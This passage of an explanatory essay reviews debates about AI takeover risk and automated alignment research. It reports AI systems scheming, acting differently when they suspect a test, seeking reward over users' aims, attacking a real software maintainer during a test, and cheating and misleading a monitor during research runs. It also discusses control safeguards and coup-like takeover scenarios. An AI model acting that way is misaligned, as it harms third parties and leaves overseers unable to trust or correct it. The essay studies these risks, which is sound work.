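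Daniel Kokotajlo also expects fairly continuous progress, but he thinks it will be too fast to provide the most useful warnings, in which an AI schemes against its maker and gains control of a data centre or the trust of the company's leaders before people catch it and shut it down. If he expected this to happen repeatedly before the first scheming AI that could win, he would expect people to learn how to control AIs that powerful, but he doesn't expect it to happen even once. Barak pictures many companies releasing models in quick succession, each slightly different from the last and, if researchers do their job, better aligned. Kokotajlo replied that developers' tests catch only some kinds of misalignment, so models will probably appear better aligned while the kinds that the tests miss could be getting worse.

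### MacAskill and Bensinger

William MacAskill made a case much like Barak's in a review on X. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares skip the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people will learn much more about what the first superintelligent systems will be like. He thought it was a mistake to conclude from the one-try premise that a gradual approach has little value. He also distinguished imperfect alignment, which he thinks today's models have, from catastrophic misalignment. He suggested that even a superintelligence with the wrong goals might be safe to live with if it disliked risk and kept its promises.

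Rob Bensinger (2025), in *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, answered with a story about a general who gets only one new soldier a day. The ruler believes that this slow growth means the general can never stage a coup. But tests of a general who is too weak for a coup are not a reliable guide to what he will do when he is strong enough. Even if the ruler could read the general's mind, found him wondering whether a coup would succeed yet, and trained him out of the thought, the training would still have to work once a coup could succeed. Bensinger, who wrote the reply with help from colleagues at MIRI, also thinks a cautious AI might find it safer to take control than to let humans build a less cautious rival.

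The general is a better test of Barak's and MacAskill's view than Bob, because the general's power grows gradually. The story shows that his incentives still change. It doesn't show how likely betrayal is, and many generals who could stage a coup never do.

Bensinger also doubts that progress will stay smooth. Barak had said he did not believe an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after a sixteen-hour run like Sable's. Bensinger replies that Sable's run was based on the recent performance of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and that the field regularly advances by steps of that size. He adds that even Paul Christiano, who probably did most to popularise the idea of a smooth takeoff, put the chance of a hard takeoff at 30 per cent in 2018. In 2022 Christiano said he might go up to 50 per cent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics,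 and he lost it. Bensinger also thinks a slower takeoff would barely help, and compares it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

He complained that critics often claim the book says work on today's AI is irrelevant to superintelligence. The authors' view is that this work is "insufficient, not irrelevant". Zvi Mowshowitz reads the book the same way, and admits that people may find it hard to believe both that we will learn a lot and that it will be nothing like enough.

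MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that alignment work will be insufficient. That work includes everything researchers will do with the help of AI, and with any extra time they gain by controlling misaligned systems or making deals with them. He saw no case that only a global moratorium would meaningfully change the risk. A commenter asked why anyone should be confident that the work will be enough. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's question, and the near-certainty in the book's title depends on the answer.

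MacAskill calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and gives 1 to 40 per cent as an example. His own estimate is 1 to 10 per cent. He is optimistic partly because he guesses that, once AI has fully automated AI research, one year will bring only three to five years of progress at current rates, though he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance to a much larger acceleration. He recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many technical and political measures that each help a bit, including ways to slow the acceleration.

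Combining several safety measures works well if they fail for different reasons. Five measures that each remove a fifth of the remaining risk would together remove about two-thirds of the original risk (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). But if they all depend on noticing when an AI is scheming, one undetected schemer could defeat all five.

Bensinger and MacAskill turned out to be closer on policy than on the odds of doom, and part of their quarrel was a misunderstanding. Bensinger thought MacAskill opposed government monitoring of computing power and wanted governments to sit back while companies raced to superintelligence. MacAskill denied both. Buck Shlegeris called the description a ridiculous straw man. Oliver Habryka thought Bensinger had read one poorly worded passage too literally, and MacAskill admitted that the wording was poor. MacAskill also had some sympathy with the complaint that his review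 lacked alarm, and said he was happy to call the current situation crazy and the option of slowing AI down extremely valuable. Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident in his reading, but still thought MacAskill had been cagey.

### Evidence from current models

Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change the expectations of the book's authors. One commenter, who shares many of their doubts, wanted models to score close to zero on every test of misbehaviour within their abilities, with no lies in their reasoning and no deleted codebases. Another warned that researchers who try to drive rates of misbehaviour to zero will mistake any fall for progress.

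Barak co-wrote a study that bears on both comments. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, 2025) measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly in a test, as a stand-in for scheming. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained o3 to reason about written rules against deception before it acted, then tested it in more than 180 environments, grouped into 26 evaluations, that were very different from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. This is modest transfer, between tasks within one model, and it supports Barak's claim that people can see bad tendencies early and reduce them.

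However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Schoen and colleagues showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. This is Greenblatt's problem on a small scale. The researchers could detect it because they could read the models' reasoning, and they warn that this may not last. Under Barak's review, one of his co-authors disagreed with him about what failure would look like. This co-author expects the observed rate of misbehaviour to fall to zero by default, which would look like progress, as models get better at recognising tests and companies train directly against whatever misbehaviour they see.

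*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Axel Højmark and colleagues, July 2026), also from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tracked a different tendency, reward-seeking, through training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's work and the training favours whatever scores well. A model that aims to help its users and one that aims to satisfy the grader will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the users want. The researchers separated the two aims, as moving the coin did in the video game. They took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions tended more towards what the grader favoured.

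Barak can argue that researchers measured this tendency as it grew, long before it could cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that it grew in the wrong direction, and that a model which aims to please its grader will pass tests for that reason. The run left out safety training, so the result doesn't show how strong the tendency is in the models people use.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports what happened when the institute's researchers replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did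 not lower the rate of attacks, although the same model, when asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

This is the kind of failure Barak predicted. It fell far short of a catastrophe, it gave researchers something to study, and later models did better in the same scenario. But Mythos 5 could often say what was wrong with the attack and still carry it out, so a model's good answers about ethics are weak evidence of how it will act. The improvement in the newer models is also hard to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone. Researchers could learn more by changing what the newer models believe about being tested. If attacks stayed rare when the models took the situation to be real, Barak would have much better evidence that alignment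 is improving from one generation to the next. An increase in attacks would mean that some of the apparent progress was only in recognising tests.

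## Could AI do the alignment research?

If new models arrive faster than people can study them, AI systems might do much of the studying. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe the usual plan, though they have doubts about it. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute. The plan relies on agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and goes roughly like this:

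1. Developers build agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and confirm that these agents are not scheming.
2. People and agents work out how to align a slightly more capable generation, and gather evidence on whether it is scheming.
3. If the evidence is good enough, the new generation joins the work on the one after it.
4. People delegate more in each round, and hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at every relevant task.

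People never have to align a superintelligence directly, because each generation of AI agents aligns the next. The early agents are also too weak to take over, which gives developers a second protection. But the first agents must be trustworthy, and each generation must be close enough to the next to align it.

### From superalignment to automated researchers

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. They meant to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and to solve the main technical problems of alignment within four years. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the team collapsed after researchers became concerned about OpenAI's negligence. Leike went to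 Anthropic, which in their view now treats using AI for alignment research as central to its strategy.

In 2026 both companies described a division of labour in which people still choose the direction. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Leike, proposes handing well-specified problems to agents so that people have more time for vaguer and riskier ones. OpenAI said in September that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It added, according to *Fortune* (2026), that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

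### The authors' two objections

Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection is that the AI needed to solve alignment would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy" (chapter 11, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, pages 188 to 192 of the first American edition). They argue that a human-level AI could not solve the problem and, if it was honest, would tell you so. You would need an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses, and you cannot trust such an AI until you have solved alignment. Josh Clymer (2025) quotes the central passage in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*.

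Yudkowsky and Soares's second objection, in the supplement, is that people could not tell which of the AI's solutions were right. Human proposals for solving alignment tend to require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. An AI that could supply this understanding could also deceive people. If developers rejected every proposal in which they found a flaw, the AI would eventually produce a flawed one too complicated for them to see what was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the field cannot reliably separate good plans from bad ones even now, when people write all the plans, nobody is trying to fool anyone and researchers have years to think.

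They also imagine an AI that tells its operators early in its development that it will betray them when it matures. The company blames alarmist material in the training data and trains the AI to stop making that prediction.

### How capable does the AI have to be?

Shlegeris wanted the book to answer more thoughtful plans, but he conceded that hardly any of them had been published. Clymer's review describes one of the fuller ones. He doesn't think the AI has to be smarter than humanity's geniuses. He would start with agents that reliably follow instructions on machine-learning projects that would take an expert a year, and ask them to build a successor that people can trust with two-year projects. That successor would build the next, and so on. If the project length doubled each time, it would grow from one year to 128 years in seven rounds.

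Clymer argues that a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one if it has some advantage. Many one-year agents could work together to grade a single two-year agent. They could also ask it to forecast past events and check its answers against outcomes it cannot see. As the agents become more capable, they also put more work into supervision.

Clymer also doesn't think the first agents have to be safe with unlimited power, since most people wouldn't be. A college friend who seemed kind and ethical told him that, if he could, he would kill everyone and replace them with a "computronium soup" that experienced maximum pleasure. An agent might be just as unfit to rule the world and still do a year's research as instructed. Clymer accepts that agents might already be scheming by the time they can do such research, but he sees no reason to be confident that they will be.

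One commenter replied that Claude still cheated on programming tasks that took an hour. Software can at least check whether a model has tampered with the tests for its code, but checking whether a proposed change will make a future AI more obedient is much harder. The commenter recalled an early experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because the human graders could not see the difference. Arguments about alignment could fool people in the same way. Clymer answered that people don't have to check the work of later generations of AI. A slightly weaker AI would check each generation's work, and the chain would start with an AI not much smarter than us, whose work people can mostly evaluate.

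This is a good reply to chapter 11, which assumes that a single AI has to solve the whole problem. But it makes everything depend on the first few generations, and on people judging them correctly. Ryan Greenblatt made a similar point in the comments on *Irretrievability*, where he wrote that most of the problem is handing off to AIs that will actually do a good job, without a takeover happening first.

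Another supporter of the plan described a hopeful scenario in the comments on *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. In it, the US government and the leading companies spend about two years of lead time on safety. They build AI as capable as the top human experts under "control", meaning safeguards that should hold even if the AI is scheming, and use its labour to make scheming less likely. Then they gradually relax the safeguards while training the AI to be trustworthy on open-ended work that is hard to check. They hand the safety work over to the AI as soon as it is clearly better than people, including at difficult conceptual work, because waiting for a more powerful AI would make handing over more dangerous.

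The commenter, who defended the plan, guessed that the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI might be 50 per cent even without a deliberate slowdown and with only about 5 per cent of the effort going to alignment. An opponent in the same discussion thought it extremely unlikely that AI could keep an intelligence explosion aligned if research ran at a thousand times human speed. He would rather use slightly superhuman AIs to arrange a long pause. Both put the chance of having more than a year of lead time at about 25 per cent.

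Sam Marks includes alignment research by weaker AIs among the preparations he expects could substantially reduce the risk. He says how much these preparations help depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how closely those systems resemble later ones.

The reader who compared the plan to going from alchemy to a first-try moon landing in about three years is mainly worried about time. Clymer imagines running 10,000 copies of the best researchers at ten times human speed. In three years they would do 300,000 researcher-years of work, but they would have only thirty years for research in which each step depends on the last. Isaac Newton was still practising alchemy in the 1680s, nearly three centuries before Apollo 11. The comparison exaggerates if alignment splits easily into separate problems, but it is about right if the field first needs a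 long series of discoveries. Clymer concedes that the limited time could matter, and suggests that the AIs could help arrange a short pause if they needed one.

### Why checking is so hard

Suppose an AI that nobody trusts writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem follows, whatever the AI's motives were. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but they don't have to understand the proof, which might be thousands of lines long.

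Suppose the same AI proposes a training method and predicts that it will keep a superintelligence honest. Nobody knows how to turn that prediction into a statement that Lean can check. Researchers can try the method on weaker systems, and if it fails, they will know it is bad. If it works, they still have to judge whether it will work on an AI that could take over, because they can't safely test it on one. A scheming AI could take advantage of this, and even an honest one could be wrong about the method.

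Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on honest mistakes. They call tasks with clear standards of success "crisp" and those without them "fuzzy", and are most worried about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after experiments and then relativity contradicted it. Alignment researchers who make a similar mistake may release a misaligned AI before anyone corrects them.

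Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval teaches an AI to avoid errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some will be unlike human errors. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Copies of an agent also have the same weights, so they are likely to share blind spots.

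Shared blind spots can make a safety assessment unreliable even if each piece of evidence looks sound. Suppose three tests would each miss a scheming AI one time in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. If there is also a one in twenty chance that a shared false assumption makes all three miss it, the figure rises to about 5 per cent, some fifty times higher.

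Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways forward. Developers could train agents on research that people can check and hope that good judgement carries over to the rest, or they could break hard questions into parts that people can check. The first approach requires developers to predict how training will generalise, and the second still requires someone to combine the results. The supplement's second objection is therefore stronger than its talk of traps suggests, because it applies even if the AI is doing its best. But it is only an argument that the plan could fail, and people doing the research without AI would face many of the same fuzzy questions with less help.

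### Two experiments with AI researchers

In April 2026 Wen and colleagues gave agents a small version of the problem of supervising an AI smarter than oneself. A weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The aim is for the stronger model to do as well as if every label had been correct. The score is the share of the gap that it closes:

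(its accuracy − the weak model's accuracy) ÷ (its accuracy with correct labels − the weak model's accuracy)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 0.97 in five days, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000. If the weak model were right 60 per cent of the time and the stronger one could reach 80 per cent with correct labels, those scores would mean that the stronger model was right about 65 and 79 per cent of the time, respectively. However, the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people could work at most 336 hours in seven days, even without sleep.

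The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on the mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found shortcuts. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them ignore the weak model. Throughout the main experiment, the agents could submit answers and receive a score based on the correct labels, which nobody will have for a superintelligence.

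In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and compliance with harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking) of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. They also helped on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

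Twenty-eight experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results and each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Chen and colleagues also tried something close to a single round of the plan. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the alignment of an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, using only around 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72 per cent.

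This is the best evidence so far that a weaker AI can help to align a stronger one. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on. Researchers also already knew how to measure the faults. Another version of the paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which suits the results better.

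A monitor caught cheating in 39 (2.4 per cent) of the main study's 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted the same method in search of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. One agent planned to defend a forbidden copy of a test's format by calling it "a generic pressure pattern". Chen and colleagues point out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

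The five agents working on each fault also shared a forum and a leaderboard and could build on one another's code, so a cheat the monitor missed could have spread to the others. Clymer's plan uses groups of agents to grade their successors, so it needs graders that don't pick up bad behavior from one another.

### Who designs the tests?

After their experiment, Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. METR has since asked models to design evaluations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks. But METR's staff considered none of the models' new evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated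 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at hard-to-score work, so these results may not last, but for now people still have to design the evaluations that the rest of the research depends on.

OpenAI's figures show that agents' success varies widely even on work that can be checked. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed unaided 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of those that involved monitoring a training run but, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Such code is much easier to test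 than an alignment method, so being able to check the work doesn't guarantee that agents can do it. Among tasks that took agents four to eight hours, more than half of the successes in OpenAI's September figures had needed at least one human intervention.

AI is meanwhile speeding up the research that makes AI more capable. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, summarises METR's investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration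 at Anthropic in October 2026*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

People disagree about whether alignment research can keep up with capabilities research. The commenter who set out the two-year scenario expects alignment to pull ahead, because capabilities research probably depends more on scarce computing power. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will fall behind, because capabilities progress is easier to measure, while the harder alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Even if AI sped up both kinds of research equally, people would not judge the results any faster, so doubling the speed of progress would halve the time they have to decide whether each generation of AI is fit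 to align the next.
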